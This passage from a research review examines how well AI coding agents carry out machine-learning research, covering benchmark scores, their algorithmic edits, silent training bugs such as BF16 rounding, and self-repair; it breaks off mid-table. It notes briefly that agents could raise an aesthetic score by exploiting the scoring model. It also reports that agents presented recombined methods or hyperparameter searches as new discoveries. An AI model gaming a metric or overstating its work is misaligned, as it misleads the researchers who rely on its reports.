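Here $x$ is the raw result and $\varphi$ converts it so that higher is better. The reference points $\varphi_\perp$, $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi^*$ are the converted results of a model with no information about the task, the original algorithm, and a perfect model. A submission therefore scores 0 if it is uninformative or returns no model, 0.1 if it matches the original algorithm, and 1 if it is perfect.

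In the pruning task, for example, the program must remove about 70% of the weights of OPT-6.7B, a language model, while keeping its perplexity low. The original algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and one submission reduced this to 16.2. Because perplexity is an exponential, $\varphi$ is minus its logarithm. The baseline becomes −3.98, the submission −2.79, and a perfect perplexity of 1 becomes 0:

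$$\sigma = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{-2.79 + 3.98}{0 + 3.98} \approx 0.37$$

The submission closed 30% of the distance to a perfect model. Without the logarithm, the figure would have been a misleading 71%.

### Results on the ten tasks

The study tested six combinations of model and harness, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts). That made 29 configurations, each with one attempt at every task.

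| Task | Metric | Original | Best attempt | Optimum | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a coding model | Problems solved | 0.127 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.111 |
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Distillation from a teacher model | Competition maths accuracy | 0.436 | 0.449 | 1 | 0.121 |
| Training a reward model | Preference accuracy (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 100 | 0.179 |
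| Preference optimization | Instructions followed | 0.424 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.409 |
| Reinforcement learning for images | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 23.23 | 0.714 |
| Unlearning | Balance of forgetting and utility | 0.887 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 0.207 |
| Generating molecules | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Averaging image classifiers | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.143 |
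| Pruning a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 | 0.420 |

The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 0.191. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm. More than half of these scored at least 0.09, which is close to a tie, but in 19 attempts the agent delivered no usable model.

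Two of the ten tasks, pruning and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares), account for about 70% of the average's net gain over 0.1. The mean on the other eight tasks was only 0.124.

### Is the optimum a fair yardstick?

The optimum is the best value the metric can take, whether or not any model could reach it. Five configurations reached it on Sokoban, where every puzzle has a solution, but no model could on most of the other tasks. A perplexity of 1 would require the pruned model to predict every word of an unseen text with certainty, and even the unpruned model falls far short of that. Combining 72 image classifiers won't produce one that makes no mistakes, so the best score on that task, 0.143, could be close to the practical limit or well short of it.

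The aesthetic score comes from a fixed model that predicts how attractive an image is, so an agent can raise the score by exploiting the model's weaknesses without producing better images.

The scale helps compare agents but gives little idea of how good they are in absolute terms. Results from human experts given the same four hours would be a better reference, but Chi and colleagues have none.

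The baseline is also easier to beat than it appears, because the original Sokoban program trains for only 46 of the 720 minutes (12 hours) available. The agents were instructed to write a recipe that uses the longer budget, so on this task they could improve the result just by training for longer.

### Most submissions left the learning procedure alone

Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to sort each of the agents' edits into eight categories. Four concern how the run is configured: its length and how often it saves, the hyperparameters, which checkpoint to keep, and how many weights to train. The other four concern how the model learns: the loss, the supervision signal, the update rule, and the training data. The average submission fell into about three categories.

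This analysis left out Kimi K3, which ran at only one effort level. Of the remaining 280 submissions, 263 contained a change that the model could classify. The agent changed the learning procedure in 122 of these, which averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 in which it didn't. The most common algorithmic change was to the loss (87 submissions), followed by the supervision signal (66). In 96% of the submissions, the agent changed how long training ran or how checkpoints were saved, which is unsurprising given the instructions.

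With more reasoning effort, agents changed the learning procedure more often:

| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that changed the learning procedure | 8% | 39% | 33% | 49% | 65% | 64% |
| Mean score | 0.094 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.163 | 0.196 |

(Only the GPT-5.6 models offer the lowest level, and the last mean includes Kimi K3.)

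### Does changing the algorithm cause the better scores?

Chi and colleagues argue that effort helps because it makes agents willing to attempt algorithmic changes, not because it improves the attempts themselves. Their data don't establish this. As they acknowledge, the comparison isn't randomised, and the systems that changed the learning procedure more often were already stronger. A stronger system may change the learning procedure more often and also make fewer mistakes when it does.

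Sokoban also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so the difference falls from 0.100 to 0.054. More generally, if agents tend to rewrite the algorithm on tasks with more room for improvement, the gap will partly reflect the tasks.

Reasoning effort also changes several things at once. Within Codex, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the median number of evaluations in the four hours from 4 to 16, and the median number of edited lines from 18 to 246. Agents also less often failed to deliver a model. Even if the whole gap of 0.100 were causal, raising the share of algorithmic submissions by 56 percentage points would raise the mean by 0.056, about half of the actual rise of 0.102. The rest would have to come from something else, such as more testing or better execution.

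Opus 5 is a partial exception to the pattern. It averaged between 0.272 and 0.288 at its three lower effort levels, and 0.190 and 0.225 at the two highest. The drop comes from Sokoban, which it solved perfectly at the lower levels and mostly failed at the higher ones. With one attempt per configuration, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to chance.

A more direct test would be to restore the original loss, supervision, update rule and data in the 122 submissions, keep the other edits, and run them again. Any drop in score would show how much the algorithmic changes contributed.

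### Changing direction more often isn't enough

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that deeper changes help by themselves. It compared successive versions of the programs that people and agents wrote for the same seven data-science competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts them. The agents were Codex and MLEvolve, a harness that searches a tree of solutions. Both used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and had 12 hours.

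Yan and colleagues counted how often an edit was a pivot, meaning that it changed the underlying model, the representation of the data, the objective or the validation method. Pivots are a broader category than algorithmic changes in AI4AI-Bench because they include switching to a different pre-trained model. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. The two agents ran on the same model, so how often they pivot must depend heavily on the harness.

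MLEvolve's frequent pivots generally didn't lead to better results. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three edits after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. People averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008. Codex gained about as much from its rare pivots as people did. Top human competitors also returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, usually ending with a better score than when they had left it. Codex did so once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. These rates aren't directly comparable, however, because the human competitors had weeks to work and saved only some of what they did.

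Yan and colleagues then gave Codex a planning prompt based on human practice. It prohibited repeated hyperparameter tweaks and told the agent to set up thorough validation and combine several models early. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions and changed by no more than noise in the other two. When the researchers kept the reminders but removed the planning advice, the gains disappeared. Only the prompt differed, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than AI4AI-Bench provides. But the advice mainly concerned validation and combining models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents changed the loss or the update rule more often.

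### Mostly known methods

An agent can also change how a model learns without inventing a new method. The perfect Sokoban submissions replaced GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, with imitation learning. The agents generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. In one submission, the agent also let the model play and supplied the correct move for each position it reached, a known technique called DAgger. This approach is well suited to a puzzle that ordinary software can solve, but it wouldn't work for a task where nobody can compute the right answer.

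In the pruning task, one agent added two rounds of training to a procedure that had none. It trained the pruned model to imitate the original, first layer by layer and then as a whole, which lowered the perplexity to about 13. This too is a standard technique. The original authors had chosen to prune in one pass without retraining, so the agent improved the result partly by dropping that restriction.

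Some of the agents' best work was in measurement. For the image classifiers, one agent loaded all 72 sets of weights into the processor's memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 and let the agent compare several methods properly. A known selection method and one that learned how much weight to give each classifier scored almost the same on the agent's own test, 0.7025 and 0.7020.

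In early tests, agents did poorly at producing methods that improve on the best known ones. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested agents on seven research competitions in *MLRC-BENCH*, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a simple baseline and the top human entry. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel didn't reliably perform better.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks designed to exclude gains from anything except the method. In each task, the agent may edit only one component, such as the loss or the optimizer. Shared settings such as the batch size stay within fixed limits, and the evaluator rejects models that exceed a size limit. The evaluation also covers at least three conditions, such as different datasets or model sizes, so a method has to work beyond the case it was designed for. On each metric, the worst human method scores 0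 and the best scores 50.

The best human method for each task averaged only 42.6, because different methods do best on different metrics. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 with its first version and 36.0 after up to three tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9. The agents had the complete code of the human methods, so they would usually have scored higher by resubmitting the best one than by producing a new method. They did better in some areas, such as optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods scored 41.3.

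Lyu and colleagues also told agents to tune and polish existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same under either instruction, while the weaker models did better when tuning. More freedom to edit the code didn't help, because agents often used it for changes unrelated to the method. In another test, on five pre-training tasks, agents could choose how to divide their computing budget among smaller trial runs, and only GPT-5.4 improved.

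Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they were given and presented the result as new. Agents rarely proposed new mechanisms, and when they did, they usually gave no reason to expect them to work. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search over hyperparameters and describe this as discovering a method. However, people also build new methods from old parts, and they can usually run more than the three tests the agents were allowed.

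Newer models have the same difficulty with at least one complex program outside machine learning. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and three other models on writing and improving solvers for problems such as scheduling and route planning. On a scheduling problem, programs that agents wrote from scratch beat the human-designed algorithms in the comparison. Agents also improved EAX, an expert solver for finding the shortest route through many cities, but by no more than a simple parameter adjustment did.

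## What goes wrong in training code that agents write?

Some mistakes in the training code that agents write stop the program with an error message. Others let it finish but produce a worse model, use up the available time before the model has learned much, or lose a good model between training and submission. Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, tracing the poor results in Singularity-Bench to specific faults. Larger studies have counted crashes, though mostly in code that language models wrote in a single attempt.

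### Crashes

A neural network passes arrays of numbers, called tensors, from layer to layer, and most layers accept only arrays of a particular shape. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier analysis of 3,677 failures in deep-learning code written by eight language models. Mismatched shapes caused an average of 77% of the failures at run time. In one example, a small language model wrote an image network with a layer that expected 25,088 numbers per image, or 512 grids of 7 by 7. The layer received 401,408, or 512 grids of 28 by 28. The error message gave both numbers but pointed to the line that used the layer. The mistake was in an earlier line that set the layer's size.

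Language models also call functions that don't exist, as when the same small model used `torch.nn.Concatenate`, which is not part of PyTorch. They can also rely on features that a library no longer has. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system in which agents write and run long series of machine-learning experiments. In a series on electricity data, GPT-5.2's programs used features that a recent version of PyTorch had removed. A supervising agent updated the instructions with notes on PyTorch's changes, which stopped those errors, but the failure rate stayed at 55% because of memory shortages and import errors.

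In another series, one agent's repair put an indentation error into the shared file that launched every experiment. Several later experiments crashed at startup, and by the time the supervisor found the faulty line, the series had used up its budget.

Some programs fail because of the software they depend on. *DeployBench* (2026) tested how well agents could get published research code running. Of 181 failed runs, 32 had a dependency error, such as a missing package or an incompatible version. Other recurring causes included missing checkpoints and a machine-learning library installed without GPU support.

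Crashes are only part of the problem and, as explained earlier, usually waste little time. *Deep-Bench* (2025) sorted the bugs in model-written deep-learning code by type. The most common type, with 120 cases, was code that did something other than what the prompt asked. Another 72 were calculation errors, 28 of which involved wrong shapes.

### Silent bugs

A model can still improve despite many mistakes in its training code. If part of a network gets wrong updates or none, gradient descent still adjusts the rest, so the loss falls, but the model improves less than it should. SilentTrain Bench, a set of repair exercises in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), covers a variety of these mistakes. In one exercise, an epoch finishes without processing a batch. In another, the optimizer reuses out-of-date information after a gradient goes missing.

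The best-documented problems in training code that agents wrote come from Singularity-Bench's reinforcement-learning task. The table lists the main problem in each of the eight open-weight agents' runs. The untrained model scored 0.384.

| Agent | Updates | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 1 | Export left out some of the trained weights | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 73 | No gain on the agent's own test, cause unclear | 0.437 |
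| Kimi K3, Claude Code | – | Learning rate stuck, updates lost to rounding | 0.422 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | – | Learning rate stuck | 0.415 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 4 | Too few updates | 0.410 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 2 | Session ended after 1.5 hours | 0.399 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 3 | New optimizer for every update | 0.392 |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | 72 | Training text lacked the tool outputs | 0.182 |

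### Updates too small to store

Kimi K3's program in Claude Code lost almost all its updates to rounding in BF16, the low-precision format mentioned earlier, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the distance between neighbouring BF16 values near a weight $w$:

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

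The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For a weight of 0.02, the logarithm is about −5.6, which rounds down to −6, so $u$ is $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012. BF16 can store 0.02002 and 0.02014 but no value between them.

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimizer, typically changes each weight by that much or less per step. Suppose a weight is stored in BF16 as 0.02002 and the update adds 0.000001. That is less than 1% of the way to the next value BF16 can represent, so the result is rounded back to 0.02002. A thousand such steps should raise the weight by 0.001, or 5%, but it stays at 0.02002 because every update is lost to rounding.

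An update has to exceed 0.00006, half the gap here, to change the weight. Smaller weights have narrower gaps, so a step of 0.000001 can still change weights below about 0.0005. Part of the model therefore keeps learning, and the loss can fall as if nothing were wrong.

The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, the standard 32-bit format. The optimizer adds each update to the master copy, and the program makes a rounded BF16 copy for the heavy calculations. In the example, the master copy has moved by 0.000062 after 62 steps, which is more than half the gap to the next BF16 value, so the BF16 copy rounds to 0.02014. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also notes that small updates are lost permanently without a master copy but only delayed with one.

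The master copy takes four bytes per weight, or about 120 gigabytes for a model with 30 billion weights. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both kept one, but they trained only 1.5 billion weights, so it needed only about 6 gigabytes. Opus 5 trained every weight without a master copy and raised the learning rate to 0.0000025 instead. By the formula above, a step of that size can change only weights below about 0.001, yet Opus 5's model improved from 0.384 to 0.517, so a model can still improve when many updates are lost. Kimi K3's program restarted each training cycle from a BF16 file, so the small updates could not add up.

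In reinforcement learning, a master copy doesn't completely remove the problem, because the software that generates the model's attempts usually runs on the BF16 copy. When Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B, they found that only 0.4–0.5% of the BF16 copy's weights changed at each step, and that the model generating the attempts was 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. The importance weights described earlier, which correct for outdated attempts, don't account for this lag in the usual setup because both of the probabilities they compare come from rounded weights.

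Gao and Gao propose stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average movement is correct. In the example, a step of 0.000001 would have a 0.8% chance of moving the weight to the next value. They also compute the loss on the same rounded copy that generated the attempts. In 25 pairs of runs, the two changes together raised accuracy by 6.1 points on average, with 18 clear improvements and one clear loss. Stochastic rounding alone made several runs collapse, so an agent that copied only that change, the better known of the two, could do more harm than good.

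### Optimizer state and training text

Both Kimi K3 programs also trained at the wrong learning rate. A training program often starts with a very low rate and raises it over the first steps. In PyTorch, an optimizer's saved state includes the learning rate, so reloading that state can overwrite a value the program has just set:

```
optimizer = AdamW(weights, lr=2e-6)      # the rate the agent wants now
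optimizer.load_state_dict(saved_state)   # puts back the rate saved earlier
```

Each line is correct by itself, and the program gives no warning. Zhou and colleagues report that reloading the optimizer state kept the learning rate at an early value in both programs, but they don't give the exact code.

MiniMax M3's program in Claude Code had the opposite fault. It threw the optimizer's state away and created a new optimizer for each cycle, in which it took one step. Adam divides a running average of the gradients, $\hat m$, by a running average of their size, $\sqrt{\hat v}$. After a single gradient $g$, both averages contain only that gradient, so the step is

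$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}} \approx \eta\,\frac{g}{|g|} = \pm\eta$$

Every weight then moves by the same distance, whether its gradient was large or tiny, because the program keeps only the direction of each gradient. This discards the information about which weights matter most.

The worst result came from MiniMax M3 in Codex. Its program removed the output that the computer returns after each command and joined the commands together, so the model being trained learned from conversations that could never occur. Training should adjust only the probabilities of the model's own words, but the outputs have to stay in the text because the next command depends on them.

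That program had other faults. Its parts used mismatched identifiers, which led the harness to cancel 224 of 455 attempts, and the program included 26 cancelled attempts in the training data as failures. It also used a learning rate of 0.0006 for its small set of added weights, and nearly all its attempts came from the untrained model. The model solved 33 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks before training and 9 after. In 74 of those tasks, the trained model reached the length limit at least once without issuing a command. With so many faults, it is impossible to tell how much damage the missing outputs did.

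Agents often make errors in the training text even when the training loop is sound. A chat template adds the markers that a chat model needs around each turn of a conversation. Yu and colleagues found that agents working with only a command line sometimes used the wrong template, which trains the model on a format it won't be given later. The agents also made mistakes in sequence packing, which joins short examples up to the maximum length to reduce wasted computation. If the program cuts an example at the boundary, the model may be trained on reasoning without its conclusion. If it doesn't separate neighbouring examples, the model's predictions for one example can depend on the text of the one before it. Yu and colleagues report that such mistakes led both to poor training data and to frequent crashes when the program loaded the data.

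The weakest models in Singularity-Bench's mid-training task had similar problems. Some agents packed worked solutions together without separating them, split them into pieces of about 4,000 tokens, or cut them off before the answer and added an end marker. Their models imitated long reasoning but often didn't finish it. The model that Kimi K3 trained in Claude Code hit the length limit on 78% of its competition mathematics answers, and those answers scored zero. GLM 5.3, running in Codex, trained its model mostly on complete programs that read typed input, but the test asked for single functions. The model also never marked off its code in the required way.

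A silent bug can also be in code that doesn't affect the score. In GLM 5.3's pre-training submission in Codex, the text-generation code ran every step after the prompt without any of the preceding context. The perplexity calculation used different code, so the score of 16.31 was still valid, and Zhou and colleagues accepted it after a manual review.

### Detecting silent bugs

People usually monitor training through the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradients. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes these signals as coarse, noisy and of little help in finding the cause of an error. It offers TrainCheck as an alternative, which *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested on 20 real silent errors.

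TrainCheck records what happens inside working training programs, such as which functions run and how the weights change. It derives rules from these records and checks new programs against them. One rule, for example, is that an optimizer step must change the weights. TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 errors within one training step of the fault. Detectors that monitored the loss and similar signals caught two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck's false-alarm rate stayed below 2% when its rules came from five or six working programs of the same type.

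In one previously unexplained case, a user created the optimizer before preparing the model to run on several processors. The preparation replaced the model's weights, but the optimizer still referred to the old ones. TrainCheck reported that no gradients were being reset and no weights were changing, which pointed to the cause.

The two errors that TrainCheck missed were a miscalculated number of steps, which ended training early, and a faulty function for saving the model. In both cases the individual training steps were correct, so a tool like this would probably miss many of the budget and saving failures described below.

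TrainCheck also needs working programs to learn from. With five tutorials chosen at random, it caught 76% of the errors it could otherwise detect, and it missed some that involved features the tutorials didn't use. If an agent writes a new kind of training loop, there may be no similar program for TrainCheck to learn from.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) needs only the model and one batch of data to run 18 checks, typically in about a second. One compares the loss before training with its expected value, which is about $\ln C$ for a classifier with $C$ classes, or 2.3 for ten classes. Another replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the results for the other examples stay the same. This check found a bug in a published image model, whose prediction for one image depended on the other images in the batch.

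Gwardys's torchtest2 found 78% of the bugs deliberately inserted into 191 models of types not used in developing it, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training. Among real bugs, only 3 of 28 silent or otherwise reproduced PyTorch bugs from a programming forum and 3 of 18 from TrainCheck's collection were within the scope of torchtest2. Because it tests a model before training, it can't find a fault in how the program later feeds in data or saves the result.

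Some faults need a specific test to detect. To find updates lost to BF16 rounding, an agent can copy the weights, take one optimizer step, and count how many values did not change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) used this test on models that control robots. Without an fp32 master copy, at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights were lost at every check. An agent could write the test in a few lines, but it would first have to suspect rounding.

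### Running out of time, or stopping too soon

Claude Opus 4.5's first training run on Gemma, described earlier, needed almost 15 hours when the budget was ten. In Singularity-Bench, agents more often stopped too early. Four mid-training agents used only 1.7 to 4.2 of their 12 hours because they declared the work finished, misread the clock, or ended the session while training was still running. Three of the four models that scored below the version without mid-training had been trained on less than 0.7 billion tokens, while Opus 5.5's model had been trained on 13.2 billion.

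Four of the reinforcement-learning agents submitted models trained for only one to four updates. With a learning rate of 0.000001, one Adam step moves a weight by only about a millionth, so these models are almost identical to the original. Opus 5.5's submitted model was trained for 98 updates, and the model from Miles, the professional system, for 108. Lack of data wasn't always the reason for so few updates, since five of the open-weight agents collected between 1,870 and 3,845 attempts, compared with 3,840 for Miles.

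Stopping early can also waste the updates an agent has made. Several mid-training agents submitted weights saved while the learning rate was still high, before the weights had settled. In Opus 5.5's run, lowering the rate at the end added 6.8 points on the agent's own test.

### Losing the model after training

The one training submission in Singularity-Bench that produced no score failed because of a formatting mistake outside the training code. MiniMax M3 wrote a malformed command 53 minutes into the pre-training task. Codex treated it as ordinary text and ended the session, which stopped the training program before it had saved its first checkpoint. A program that saved every ten minutes would have left a checkpoint to submit.

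In Codex, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote export code that silently left out the trained expert weights of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model keeps most of its weights in separate blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The loss mattered little here because the agent had made only one update, but the same code would have discarded much of a longer run's work. Opus 5.5's program avoided this kind of error by checking that the weights it sent to the generating software matched the trained ones bit for bit.

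An agent can also evaluate the wrong checkpoint even when it has saved the right files. MiniMax M3, running in Claude Code, chose its final checkpoint because of a 50% success rate that belonged to the previous one. When Yu and colleagues removed AutoTrainess's planning and record-keeping, the agent similarly lost track of which model to evaluate, which server was running, and which earlier fixes to reuse.

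### What a predefined script removes, leaves and hides

A script that people have tested from start to finish prevents most crashes from mismatched shapes and invented functions, and most failures in saving and exporting. A library update can still break it, and unsuitable settings can still exhaust the memory, as they did in up to 61% of trials in the autoresearch comparison. The agent is also still responsible for the data, the learning rate and the time limit. When Yu and colleagues removed AutoTrainess's data procedures but kept its fixed training library, data errors often surfaced only when training began.

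Training can also go wrong silently because of faults that neither the agent nor the script's author wrote. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors from GitHub, forums and industry reports. User code caused 32% of them, training frameworks another 32%, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. Most of the reports came from the issue pages of software libraries, so the true share caused by user code is probably higher.

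One framework bug affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained on 384 processors. The software split large layers across processors but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each one, and these copies had to stay identical. The bug limited the size of the gradients for these layers on the first processor but not on the others, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers didn't notice for ten days.

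Silent bugs can persist for years in widely used software. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) argues that researchers have studied silent bugs in users' programs and libraries but neglected compilers. The fastest pre-training agents in Singularity-Bench had to modify the compiler software for a new processor, so they depended on this less-studied kind of software.

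Software that runs trained models can also have silent errors, which can make good training code look faulty. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a popular system for running language models, that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on one test by almost 30% without an error message. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. An agent that evaluated its own Gemma model with this software could easily have blamed its training code. EKKA finds such faults by comparing each part's output with that of a slower, trusted implementation, and identified the cause at the first attempt in 80% of cases.

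Singh's study shows that a predefined script can already contain the BF16 fault. In nine of the 12 open codebases it examined for fine-tuning robot models, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in BF16 without a master copy. Five of the nine trained only small added weights at higher learning rates, where updates as large as the learning rate are not lost to rounding. The other four trained full sets of weights and were at much greater risk.

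One of the four was LeRobot, an open robotics library. When Singh followed its documented recipe for a model called π0.5, the trained model succeeded on 89.0% of simulated tasks, compared with 97.7% with a master copy. At a tenth of the learning rate, success fell to 5.1% without the master copy and 80.9% with it. Even then the loss fell steadily, to 0.25 without the master copy and 0.19 with it, so the failed run would have looked healthy to an agent watching the log.

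Singh read the code for SmolVLA, a smaller model in the same library, and judged its default recipe safe. The fault appeared only when Singh ran the recipe and found 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights in BF16. The program accepts a setting for full precision but ignores it. The fix is a one-line code change, which an agent allowed only to launch and configure the script can't make.

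## Can agents find and fix their own bugs?

Agents can usually fix a bug that stops the program, because the error message gives them somewhere to start. They are less reliable when the program finishes but produces a wrong result. In one test on machine-learning projects with planted bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed the bug in 21 of 22 projects with a single bug. When each project had ten bugs, it fixed all ten in only three projects.

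### The four steps of a repair

To fix a bug, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find its cause, change the code, and check that the change worked. In training code, the evidence an agent has at each step depends on whether the bug causes a crash.

| Step | After a crash | With a silent bug |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The run stops with an error message | The run finishes, perhaps with a lower score than expected |
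| Locate | The message names a line, though the mistake may lie earlier | Any part of the program could be responsible |
| Change | Often a single line | The fault may lie in how two correct parts fit together |
| Verify | The program gets past that line | The agent needs a test of the suspect part, or another training run with a noisy score |

An agent can detect a problem but fail to diagnose it. In Singularity-Bench's reinforcement-learning task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 73 updates in Claude Code without any gain on its own test, which gave it good evidence of a problem but no evidence of the cause.

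### Repairing or starting again

If an agent gets a program right on the fourth try, the three repairs may deserve the credit, or the agent may just have needed four tries. A fair test compares repair with an equal number of fresh attempts. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a repair with constant probability $r$. The chances of success within $k$ tries are

$$P_{\text{fresh}} = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P_{\text{repair}} = 1-(1-p)(1-r)^{k-1}$$

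In the first case, the agent fails only if all $k$ fresh attempts fail. In the second, it fails only if the first draft and all $k-1$ repairs fail. Both expressions contain one factor of $(1-p)$ for the first draft, so repair is more likely to succeed than fresh attempts only if $r$ is greater than $p$.

If each fresh attempt has a $p = 0.3$ chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 76% of the time. One attempt followed by up to three repairs succeeds 64% of the time if each repair has an $r = 0.2$ chance of working, and 85% if $r = 0.4$. Someone who saw only the rise from 30% to 64% would think the agent with $r = 0.2$ was good at debugging, even though starting over each time would succeed more often.

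The formulas assume that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. If $p$ is 0.6 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half, the average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one of four fresh attempts succeeds is only 49%. Repairs can also fail together, because each may keep the mistaken idea behind the first draft.

The formulas also assume that a repair takes as long as a fresh attempt. Supplying a missing file takes minutes, while a new program may need hours of training. If a fresh attempt takes twice as long as a repair, the time for four fresh attempts is enough for one draft and six repairs. At $r = 0.2$, the draft and repairs together succeed 82% of the time, so repair is now the better strategy. But a correction to the loss function may require repeating the whole training run, in which case repair saves little time.

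The last assumption is that the agent can recognise success, which fails when a bug is silent. Suppose 30% of fresh programs are correct, 50% crash and 20% have a silent bug, and the agent stops at the first program that finishes. Within four tries it gets a correct program 56% of the time, compared with 76% if it could recognise success. Unlimited tries would only raise the 56% to 60%. A higher $r$ wouldn't fix silent bugs, because the agent never tries to repair a program it believes is correct.

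### Early experiments on short programs

Most research on self-repair has used short programs with tests that run in seconds. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models run their code, explain it line by line and revise it, for up to ten rounds. This raised GPT-4's success rate from 77.3% to 90.4% on 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, each with ten tests. When the models couldn't run the tests, GPT-4 reached only 78.4% and GPT-3.5 didn't improve, and Chen and colleagues found that both models tended to be overconfident in their first answers.

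Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave GPT-4 300 programming problems and compared repairing its programs with making only fresh attempts. Both approaches were allowed the same total number of programs, including first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times that of fresh attempts alone. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times, or slightly worse. Extra drafts helped more than extra repairs, probably because they made it more likely that at least one draft was close to correct.

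GPT-4 had particular trouble locating the fault. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs, then had GPT-4 write repairs based on their explanations. These repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. GPT-4 could easily notice bugs and verify repairs here because it had the full set of tests.

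Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repair stops helping. They ran 18 models on HumanEval, the set of short Python functions from the Gemma example, and fitted a curve to the contribution of each further attempt:

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

$E_0$ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, $\lambda$ is the rate of decay, and $t_{1/2}$ is the number of attempts after which effectiveness has halved. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, $\lambda$ was 0.77, so effectiveness halved after about 0.9 attempts and had fallen by 80% after 2.1. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fitted some models poorly, and it couldn't be fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model solved everything too quickly.

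The curve could fall even if models don't get worse at debugging. One possible reason, given in an earlier paper by Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), is that capable models fix the easier problems first and leave few solvable ones for later attempts. To see whether a clean start would help, Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through for nine models but kept the total at six attempts. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 82.3%, and every model improved with at least one of the two timings they tried. Two models did worse with the earlier timing, but only by one problem each. So at least some of the failures came from persisting with a bad draft.

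### Newer models and longer repair loops

Stronger models benefit more from error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models five tries at each HumanEval problem, either as one draft and four repairs or as five fresh attempts.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
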